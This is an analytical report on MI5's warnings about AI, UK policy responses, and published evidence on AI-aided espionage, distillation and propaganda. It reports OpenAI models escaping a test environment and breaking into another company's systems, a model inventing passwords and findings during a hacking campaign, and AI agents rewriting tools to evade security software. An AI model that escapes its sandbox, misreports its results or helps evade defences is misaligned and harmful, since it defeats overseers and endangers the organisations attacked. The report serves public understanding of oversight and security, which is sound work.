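He worries most that AI could change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons, which has not happened yet. Constantin contrasts this with the views of experts the Guardian consulted the next day. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considered well-resourced groups and states the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not replace it. Know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big obstacles. If she is right, a trained biologist with a laboratory and money who asks a chatbot about pathogens is more worrying than a lone extremist who does the same.

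Speaking about AI itself, McCallum said that people have never had to deal with "an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had described a different danger, that AI might evade control. AI can do that without being smarter than people in general, as the OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. A much smarter system might also still do as it is told. The 2025 warning is more useful to anyone who has to prepare, because engineers can test for evasion and monitor it, while it is harder to know what to do about an opponent when all one knows is that it will be smarter.

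### Misuse and hazard in the two speeches

| Year | What McCallum said about AI | Observation or possibility | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | British security services use it to work more effectively | Observation | None: the services' own use |
| 2025 | Terrorists use it for propaganda and to study targets | Observation | Tool |
| 2025 | States use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks | Observation | Tool |
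| 2025 | Autonomous systems may evade human oversight and control | Possibility | Hazard |
| 2025 | It would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm | Possibility | Hazard |
| 2026 | It is supercharging the contest between cyber attackers and defenders | Observation | Tool, for the attackers' half |
| 2026 | It can produce propaganda tailored to each person | Possibility | Tool |
| 2026 | MI5 has caught terrorists seeking to exploit it | Observation of attempts | Tool |
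| 2026 | AI-enabled drones add a new twist | Unclear | Tool |
| 2026 | It could change the stakes on bioweapons | Possibility | Tool |
| 2026 | People have never faced an actor smarter than themselves | General statement | Hazard |
| 2026 | It presents a risk in itself | General statement | Hazard |
| 2026 | Polarising algorithms reach teenagers in their bedrooms | Observation | None: companies run the algorithms |

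Two of the five statements from 2025 describe a hazard, as do two of the eight from 2026. McCallum therefore said more about AI in the second year mainly because he said more about misuse. The exact numbers mean little, since they depend on which remarks journalists reported and how those remarks are divided into statements.

McCallum's remark about a smarter actor was difficult to classify because he did not describe any harm or explain how people would come to be "facing" an AI system rather than using it. It goes under "hazard" because he called the AI an actor and did not mention anyone controlling it. If he had said that a hostile state would own the smarter system, the remark would go under "AI as tool".

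### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

AITAC is part of MI5 and draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, writes that AITAC will produce "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with public information and the partners' knowledge.

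The choice of partners suggests that the centre will focus on people who misuse AI. The crime agency pursues criminals, and the NCSC mostly sees intrusions by human attackers. Only the AI Security Institute mainly studies how the models themselves behave, and Khanna describes even its cooperation with the intelligence agencies as a way to keep an edge over people who want to misuse AI. The centre could still assess loss of control, since "AI threat" is broad enough to include it, but the public description does not commit it to doing so.

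| | AI Security Institute | AI Threat Assessment Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | MI5 |
| Began | November 2023 | Announced October 2026 |
| Main work | Tests advanced models and researches safeguards | Assesses which AI threats are real |
| Main evidence | Models that developers choose to share | Intelligence, partners' findings and public information |
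| Main audience | Government, researchers and developers | Government |

A finding by the AI Security Institute shows how the two could help each other. The institute tested the hacking abilities of leading open models, which anyone can download, and found that two recent Chinese ones performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if the institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, AITAC has perhaps half a year to work out who would want it before a comparable model is freely available. The gap also matters for hazards, because a developer can switch off a misbehaving closed model but cannot recall every copy of an open one. The institute measured only hacking in this test, and the gap may be different for biology or deception.

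Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. This makes sense for a question such as whether a particular group has used AI to plan an attack, because a minister who gets three answers may choose the most convenient one. It makes less sense for loss of control, where experts disagree about the basic likelihood and no intelligence report will settle the matter. If half the analysts think an event has a 1% chance and the other half think it has a 40% chance, a single estimate of about 20% would match nobody's view. It would be more useful to give ministers both figures and the reasons for them.

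### Ministers and Parliament

The day before McCallum's 2026 speech, the government went further than he did by naming "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight" in a Cabinet Office press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The wording is close to McCallum's from the year before. It appears in a passage on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers want to strengthen to better protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks.

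Under the plan, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The government thinks such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it is used to. The government will also look at how organisations can identify and report near misses, and it promises to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Ministers have yet to work out the details with parliamentarians and technical experts.

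The bill's purpose limits what these changes could achieve. Better protection would help a hospital keep running if an AI agent got into its network, whether or not a criminal had sent the agent, but it would not by itself stop a developer from releasing the agent. AI minister Kanishka Narayan appealed to companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, and said the government would legislate wherever necessary.

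OpenAI gave evidence to MPs on the same day as McCallum's speech. Its representative said of rogue AI, "I cannot assure the committee", and the company said more incidents might come to light. Companies have an incentive to reassure a parliamentary committee, so OpenAI's refusal to do so deserves some weight. But any careful witness might be this cautious about events nobody has yet investigated, and the answer does not show how many incidents there were or how serious they were.

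On 30 November, prime minister Andy Burnham discussed the risk from AI systems themselves with the Liaison Committee of senior MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he called on countries to agree on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also told the committee that, on the evidence so far, hackers had used AI to help them attack the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. This attack was his evidence that people misuse AI, whereas his warning about control concerned what AI systems might do in future.

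Within fourteen months, a heavily hedged passage in McCallum's speech had become a principle that the prime minister wanted other countries to sign. McCallum may have made the subject more respectable in Whitehall, but the incidents of 2026 are a more likely cause of the new measures, because the government's plans focus on AI agents and near misses.

### What supports the warning

McCallum's two best-known arguments in 2026 are more about people than about AI. He argued that history offers no example of humans dealing with something smarter than themselves. He also cited his own record, saying that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and learned to judge them soberly, and that he was "not easy to alarm".

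The two arguments conflict. If nobody has experience of a smarter opponent, 30 years of judging threats from human beings is a poor guide to this one. His record is a good reason to believe him about terrorists who try to use AI, since he and his officers have handled many terrorist cases and can tell a serious plotter from a fantasist. On whether an AI system could escape control, he relies on other people's research, which he follows intelligently.

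MI5 might hold better evidence in secret, but secrecy is a weaker explanation here than for espionage. The most direct evidence about how a model behaves comes from developers and independent testers, who can often publish what they find without exposing an informant. An exception would be intelligence about an accident in a foreign laboratory, which a government might well want to hide.

The AI Security Institute is closer to the evidence than MI5. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. According to The Straits Times, the institute thinks that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

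This statement is more useful than either of McCallum's because it can be checked. A developer who disagrees could describe a method of control and show that it still works as models improve. The institute also makes a narrower claim, that nobody can yet guarantee control of stronger systems. Control could still turn out to be easy, but developers should not release those systems on the chance that it will.

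Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. It therefore has a reason not to offend them, which makes its public criticism of their safety methods more credible. A government body that warns of a grave problem may also hope for more money or stronger powers, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as on "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. The incentive to keep companies' goodwill seems stronger, because losing access to their models would leave the institute with much less to study.

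The July incident at OpenAI remains better evidence of how AI systems actually behave than any speech. It supports McCallum's 2025 sentence quite well, since AI systems did get round the limits people had set for them. It supports his 2026 remark much less, because models that exceed their instructions in a test fall far short of an actor that can out-think humanity.

### Two critics of the speech

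Dominic Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, was unimpressed by the 2026 speech. In *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (2026), he compares it to the script of a spy film, citing the AI drones and bioweapons. He also argues that one of MI5's main aims, besides defending the state, is to survive in a fierce competition for public money.

The film comparison is awkward for McCallum, who had promised the year before to avoid Hollywood scenarios. But it is aimed at his claims about misuse, and he said MI5 had caught people attempting at least one of the misuses he described. The point about money is fair, since the speech announced a new centre inside MI5, but it is weaker against the warning about AI itself. If ministers took that warning seriously, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC would have at least as good a claim to the funds, since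 the Cabinet Office gave them the job of planning for incidents with AI agents.

Adler's own account gives another reason to doubt that McCallum inflates every threat. Prime Minister Burnham had made claims that week about the effect of Russian propaganda on the 2016 Brexit referendum, and McCallum responded that the Russian trolls "didn't appear to do all that much" over the years. A spy chief who only wanted a bigger budget would have agreed with Burnham. Since McCallum was willing to call this threat small, it is somewhat more likely that he is sincere when he describes another as serious.

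Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes nearly the opposite view. She welcomes AITAC and thinks AI deserved its prominence in the speech, because any militant group with internet access can now produce highly personalised material. Her example of this kind of misuse is News Harvest, a programme that Islamic State supporters made with AI. After the 2024 attack on a concert hall in Russia, it featured an artificial newsreader in combat fatigues.

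Pandith complains that McCallum barely mentioned algorithms. He referred in passing to "polarizing algorithms" and what they show teenagers, and described a thirteen-year-old whom MI5 was investigating. She thinks he greatly understated how much social media helps to radicalise people that young.

Her criticism bears on the argument about hazards, though she does not say so. Recommendation algorithms already contribute to harm that no extremist planned and that the companies did not intend. If MI5 can concern itself with future AI systems that nobody directs, it needs a reason for giving present ones so little time. The usual reason is that the companies can still change their algorithms or switch them off. The same is true of nearly every AI agent in use today, so this reason does not fully distinguish the two cases.

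### Whether loss of control is MI5's business

The Security Service Act 1989 does not exclude the risk from AI systems themselves. It gives MI5 the task of protecting national security and names espionage, terrorism, sabotage and a few other threats "in particular", which makes them priorities rather than limits. The laws governing Canada's CSIS and Australia's ASIO are narrower. This may help to explain why MI5's director general raised the subject and his counterparts did not, although nothing stops them from mentioning it in a speech.

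MI5's skills are a better argument against giving it the lead. Its officers recruit informants, follow suspects and intercept their messages, none of which reveals what a model learned in training. Intelligence analysts usually judge a threat by asking what a group wants and what it can do. The first question may have no useful answer for an AI system that disables a safeguard because the safeguard slows down its task. An officer who has spent a career looking for the people behind events might keep looking for them when no one was involved.

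Secrecy is another problem, because near-miss reporting only helps if the people who run similar systems quickly learn what went wrong. MI5 shares information with selected partners, often after long thought about protecting its sources. If an AI agent goes badly wrong at a company, a hospital using the same agent needs to hear about it within hours. The NCSC is used to publishing warnings of this kind, and the AI Security Institute publishes much of its research.

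Studying the risk from AI systems would also take analysts away from MI5's other work. McCallum said that the service's caseload on state threats had quadrupled in a decade and that it now devotes more resources to them than it did during the Cold War. Adler considers the service already badly underprepared for foreign terrorism. Analysts who study a hazard that may never materialise are unavailable for cases in which somebody may die this month. Reassigning several hundred analysts would affect that work, but reassigning ten would make little difference to a service that handles thousands of leads.

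MI5 has one kind of relevant experience that the technical bodies lack. An AI system that behaves well under test and differently afterwards resembles a double agent, and counterintelligence officers have long dealt with people who pass every interview. They compare what a source tells them with records the source cannot alter, and they give different sources different information to see which version leaks. The cyber agencies' guidance on AI agents similarly advises checking an agent's reports against independent logs. It is uncertain how far the analogy holds. Officers who run human agents can rely on motives such as money, fear and vanity, which may not help them understand a model.

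The case for involving MI5 is strongest in the first hours of an incident. When software breaks into a government network, the network's owner may not know whether a hostile state sent it, a criminal lost control of it or a company's test went wrong. The official review of the OpenAI incident found that Australia's procedures were not designed for the last of these. MI5 and its partners could help establish whether a foreign intelligence service was responsible, while the AI Security Institute worked with the developer to find out what the model was doing. If one waited for the other to finish, they would lose the time in which the software could still be contained.

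## Court cases, company reports and experiments that test the services' claims

Courts, AI companies and academic researchers have published evidence that outsiders can examine more closely than anything in the security services' reports. This evidence supports the services' claims about AI in cyberattacks better than their own examples do. The evidence on theft shows that people have taken American AI technology for use in China, but not that the Chinese state told them to. The evidence on interference shows that AI can change opinions in an experiment, but studies of real campaigns have mostly measured how much the propagandists published.

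A criminal trial is the strictest test of a claim about one person, because the defence can challenge the evidence and prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But trials provide no evidence about people who were never caught. An AI company can read what a hacker typed into its model, which neither the victim nor a security service normally can. But the company cannot see what the same hacker did with a rival's model, and outsiders can rarely check its account. A randomised experiment can show that a message changed people's opinions, although paid volunteers are not much like people scrolling through social media.

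### A Google engineer's stolen files

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official calls this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the espionage convictions stood for less than seven months.

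According to the evidence at trial, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A company that had them could learn how to build the machines that train large AI models, though it would still need the chips and the engineers. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

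On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power, and to his plans to assist two state-controlled entities. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

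Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and that view may help to explain the short sentence.

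Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A government needs much less proof to impose sanctions than to win a conviction, so these sanctions add little to the evidence about the Chinese state's role.

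The theft convictions confirm that AI is worth stealing, as the German BfV and Canada's CSIS said. But both services wrote about foreign states that want AI, while the judge saw Ding as a man who wanted to get rich. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. The difference may matter less once the technology is in China, since Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work, but it matters a good deal to an employer deciding what to look for. Ding applied to the talent plan himself, so a company that watched only for foreign recruiters would have missed him.

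### The Dutch chip files

A Dutch court faced a similar question in 2025, in a case about chips rather than AI. On 10 July, the Rotterdam District Court sentenced German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked for the chip companies ASML and NXP, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and illegally providing technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for four years and said he had sold manuals and technical documents from ASML, NXP and the start-up Mapper, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). The court found too little evidence that he had been paid.

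The files concerned microchip manufacturing, and the Associated Press (2025) reports that Aksenov had shared information about setting up a production line in Russia. He admitted sending files to a person there. The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks.

This is one of the few cases in which a security service's claim about technology theft came up in open court. The Dutch AIVD stated that Aksenov had been in contact with a Russian who worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Dutch News' *ASML worker arrested last year had links to Russian agency AVR* (2025). Such contact would make this espionage in the ordinary sense, but neither of the offences in the verdict depends on a link to an intelligence service. The judgment confirms that the files went to Russia, while the evidence for the SVR connection remains mainly the AIVD's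 statement.

In a passage translated in Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), the judges also said it made no difference that some of the files might be outdated, because old information can be very valuable to a country that is further behind. Defendants in AI cases are likely to object that the files are outdated. AI secrets age faster than most, but a two-year-old supercomputer design could still save years of work for someone who has never built one.

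Prosecutors have brought more cases over AI hardware than over software theft. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national was sentenced in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The Next Web also mentions charges against the co-founder of the server company Super Micro and the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan. The larger number of hardware cases does not mean that smuggling is more common than software theft, because a smuggled server has to cross a border and leaves shipping records, while someone can copy a file in seconds without the owner noticing.

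Cases against states and the companies they own are harder still. In July 2026 the Department of Justice dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case was dropped "with prejudice", so the department cannot bring the charges again. Prosecutors can put an engineer in California in prison, but they have little power over a company that doesn't have to come to court. A shortage of convictions that name a foreign state is therefore weak evidence that states are not involved.

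### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation lets a developer copy an AI model's abilities without breaking into the laboratory. The developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers object when competitors do it to them in secret, using false accounts.

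In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to US senators. Constantin (2026) reports the letter's figures in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
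|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | |
| Alibaba (April to June 2026) | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |

By September, Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives Alibaba's total as 151 million queries in its headline, five times the number in the June letter.

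Anthropic's evidence on who was responsible is fairly detailed. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It would be strange for a reseller's ordinary customers to switch together that quickly.

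The evidence on what the companies gained is thinner. For scale, suppose that Claude's answers to DeepSeek averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words):

- 150,000 × 2,000 = 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model;
- DeepSeek's own account of its R1 model describes a late stage of training that used about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 would be about 19% of that.

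The copied answers could therefore add little to a model's general knowledge and still be important for teaching it to reason. The number of exchanges cannot show whether they were important in this way.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the cost of the copied data. Two months after Anthropic's accusation, the Dutch AIVD had cited DeepSeek as an example of China's remarkable achievements with less advanced chips, without mentioning copying.

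The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company trained R1 and V3 by copying American models, and they list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them. Those three came out in August and September 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, appeared a month after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but then the stated period is wrong. The mistake is careless in a document that accuses named companies, and it suggests that readers should check the details even when the general finding is sound.

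The agencies write that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the American intelligence scale, "likely" means a chance of 55–80%. Awareness is also much less than direction, since a government may know what its companies are doing and let them do it. As in Ding's case, there is good evidence that technology was taken but poor evidence of the state's involvement.

OpenAI has reported a similar campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government share information about these campaigns, so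 their accusations do not come from three independent investigations.

The companies also have commercial reasons to complain. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a Chinese AI expert replies that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to protect its monopoly. Distillation is common, but that does not explain the tens of thousands of false accounts.

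The BfV's list of ways knowledge reaches China covers company purchases, visiting researchers and approaches on LinkedIn, but not mass querying of AI models. CSIS's advice to companies also omits it. The omission is partly excusable because the best-documented victims are American. But a European or Canadian company that sells access to a strong model has the same weakness, and would not learn of it from its own country's annual report.

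### The joint warning of 2023 and Secure Innovation

The Five Eyes services jointly warned technology companies well before any of these verdicts. On 17 October 2023, the heads of the FBI, MI5, ASIO, CSIS and NZSIS appeared in public together for the first time, at Stanford University. They accused China of stealing intellectual property on an unprecedented scale and named AI among the fields at risk. McCallum said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

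That figure counts approaches, not thefts, and MI5 did not publish the data behind it. The broader warning has held up better than many statements in the services' annual reports. Ding had already copied his files when the five chiefs spoke, and prosecutors charged him five months later.

The services launched common advice at the same event, under the name Secure Innovation. It is written for small technology companies that have no security department, and has five principles:

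| Principle | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Know the threats | Work out who might want its technology and how they could get it |
| Secure your business environment | Put a senior person in charge of security, identify the most valuable assets and limit access to them |
| Secure your products | Build security in from the design stage and protect the intellectual property |
| Secure your partnerships | Check investors, suppliers and research partners before sharing anything with them |
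| Secure your growth | Plan for the new risks that come with foreign markets and new staff |

The advice on access fits both the Ding and Aksenov cases, since each man took files from his employer. But it is harder to follow than it sounds, as Ding copied documents from Google for about a year even though the company has far more security staff than any start-up.

The advice on partnerships would do little against distillation, because the copier is a customer, not a partner, and a company cannot interview everyone who opens an account. The American agencies' 2026 advisory instead recommends looking for unusual patterns of use, quietly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies. Changing the answers is the most questionable of these measures, because a researcher who asks thousands of similar questions for a legitimate study might be mistaken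 for a copier and get worse answers without knowing it.

It is difficult to test whether Secure Innovation prevents theft, because a company that follows all five principles and loses nothing may have good security, or nobody may have tried to steal from it.

### State hackers who use commercial AI

Disclosures by AI companies provide the most information missing from the services' reports. The AIVD, BfV and CSIS reports on 2025 made general statements about AI but described no cyberattack that used it. Anthropic had published an account of such an attack five months before the first of those reports came out.

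Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude to do an estimated 80–90% of the practical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points in each intrusion. The group tried to enter about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

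The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to spend part of the time they had saved checking its results.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work. People did the rest, which included choosing the victims and deciding whether to go ahead, so the operation still depended on them completely. Even so, AI's share is far higher than a reader would expect from AIVD's phrase about attackers who can automate "some of the work".

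Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026. Its main espionage case concerns a Russian group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments link to the SVR. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

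The group used AI at every stage, from finding victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised one of its tools, AI agents rewrote the tool and tested it until the software no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Defenders have traditionally relied on forcing attackers to rewrite their tools each time they are identified, but rewriting takes an attacker much less work if a machine does it.

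This case supports the finding by AIVD and MIVD that Russian attackers automate their work with AI, and provides a named example. It also supports the forecast by Norway's PST that AI would play a key role in cyber operations in 2026, although Anthropic names no Norwegian victim.

Anthropic's report includes a case of state-linked hackers targeting AI technology, which the European services' reports lack. A Russian group stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic writes that the group appeared particularly interested in AI-related vision software. The victims were drone makers and their suppliers, not large AI developers.

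Criminals have made similar progress. One group of data thieves went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation by the group, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. That conclusion goes beyond the May 2025 forecast by Britain's NCSC, which expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations.

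The NCSC also forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. These cases come close to contradicting that forecast, but people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

Investigators have often inferred that a state was behind an attack because the attack took so much skill and money. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. If that is right, the services will have to rely more on other evidence, such as informants and intercepted messages, which they are least willing to publish.

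State-linked users have also asked Claude for help with matters other than hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces, according to Basu (2026) in *Anthropic report*. The services' annual reports barely mention this kind of military use of ordinary commercial chatbots.

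Anthropic's account of its own product may be biased, because the company profits from the belief that its models are powerful, and describing Claude as dangerous also implies that it is capable. But admitting that spies used its model for months is embarrassing for the company. Anthropic also published technical details that other security companies can compare with their own findings, and it notes that Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026.

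The larger problem is that Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. The company also saw only what happened on Claude. It found no hacking with its strongest models, which may mean that the safeguards worked or that hackers got past them unnoticed. Hackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers will not appear in any company's report.

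### How much AI can persuade

The services' claims about interference are usually that AI lets a state produce more propaganda, in more languages, with better fakes. Influence operations fill 40 pages of Anthropic's September report. But a company can only see what people wrote with its model, so finding out whether anyone believed it requires experiments.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones with the same message (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the central claim. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025). Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued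 for one of the candidates in a real election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025).

| Study | What people did | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Read one article, or none | 24% agreed with the claim without an article, 47% after human-written propaganda, 44% after the GPT-3 version |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Talked to a model about one of 707 issues | About 9 points on a 100-point scale on average; about 16 with a model optimised to persuade |
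| Lin and colleagues, United States | Talked to a model about Harris or Trump | Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Harris; likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Talked to a model about the leading candidates | About 10 points among opposing voters |

The GPT-3 result shows that even an old model could write propaganda nearly as persuasive as propaganda written by people. This only partly supports the services' claim about quality. GPT-3 was no more persuasive than human propagandists, so its main advantage was that it wrote faster and more cheaply.

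Conversations with a model are more worrying because they used to be too expensive for propagandists. People changed their minds mostly when the model gave them a lot of facts and evidence, but the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. A state that does not care about accuracy would readily use those methods.

The same experiments cast doubt on one of the more popular warnings, at least for ordinary political opinions. McCallum said in 2026 that AI could produce propaganda tailored to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model personal information about the listener added less than one point to its effect. Tailoring may work better on people who are already looking for an extremist group, whom these experiments did not study.

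The effects are also likely to be smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas a foreign state first has to find people willing to argue with a stranger for several minutes. No friend, newspaper or opposing campaign countered the model's arguments. Roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later. The American result suggests that people are harder to persuade about a choice they have heard about every day for a year. However, all these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may be too low for the newest ones.

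### From output to influence

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign in *Generative propaganda*. DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet, started using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. Its daily output then more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

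This is the best confirmation of the services' statements about disinformation. It shows that AI let the site publish more without losing quality. DCWeekly was also an outlet for STORM-1516, the Russian campaign that the BfV described at length without mentioning AI. Evidence that the campaign used AI had been public for months when the BfV wrote its report on 2025, so on this point the service lagged behind researchers who had only the website to work from.

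Publishing more articles does not necessarily increase influence. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the best-known Russian operation by combining a survey of about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of the posts that could have reached them. They found that 1% of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

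That operation produced plenty of posts without generative AI, but they mainly reached people who already agreed with them. The AI-enabled election campaigns in the Canadian count for 2023 and 2024 had the same lack of reach. AI would help such operations most if it let them reach new people, which cheaper writing does not do.

The Norwegian Intelligence Service and Estonia's KAPO both described Russian efforts to get propaganda into chatbots' answers, and the efforts are real. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 on websites that hardly anyone visits, which makes more sense if the articles are meant for machines rather than people.

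Two attempts to measure the result produced very different figures. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda websites in 8%.

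The choice of questions explains much of the gap. NewsGuard picked claims that it knew the network had promoted, and it worded some questions as if the claim were true or asked for an article based on it. Its figure shows how badly a chatbot can fail when someone tries to make it repeat a false claim. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see.

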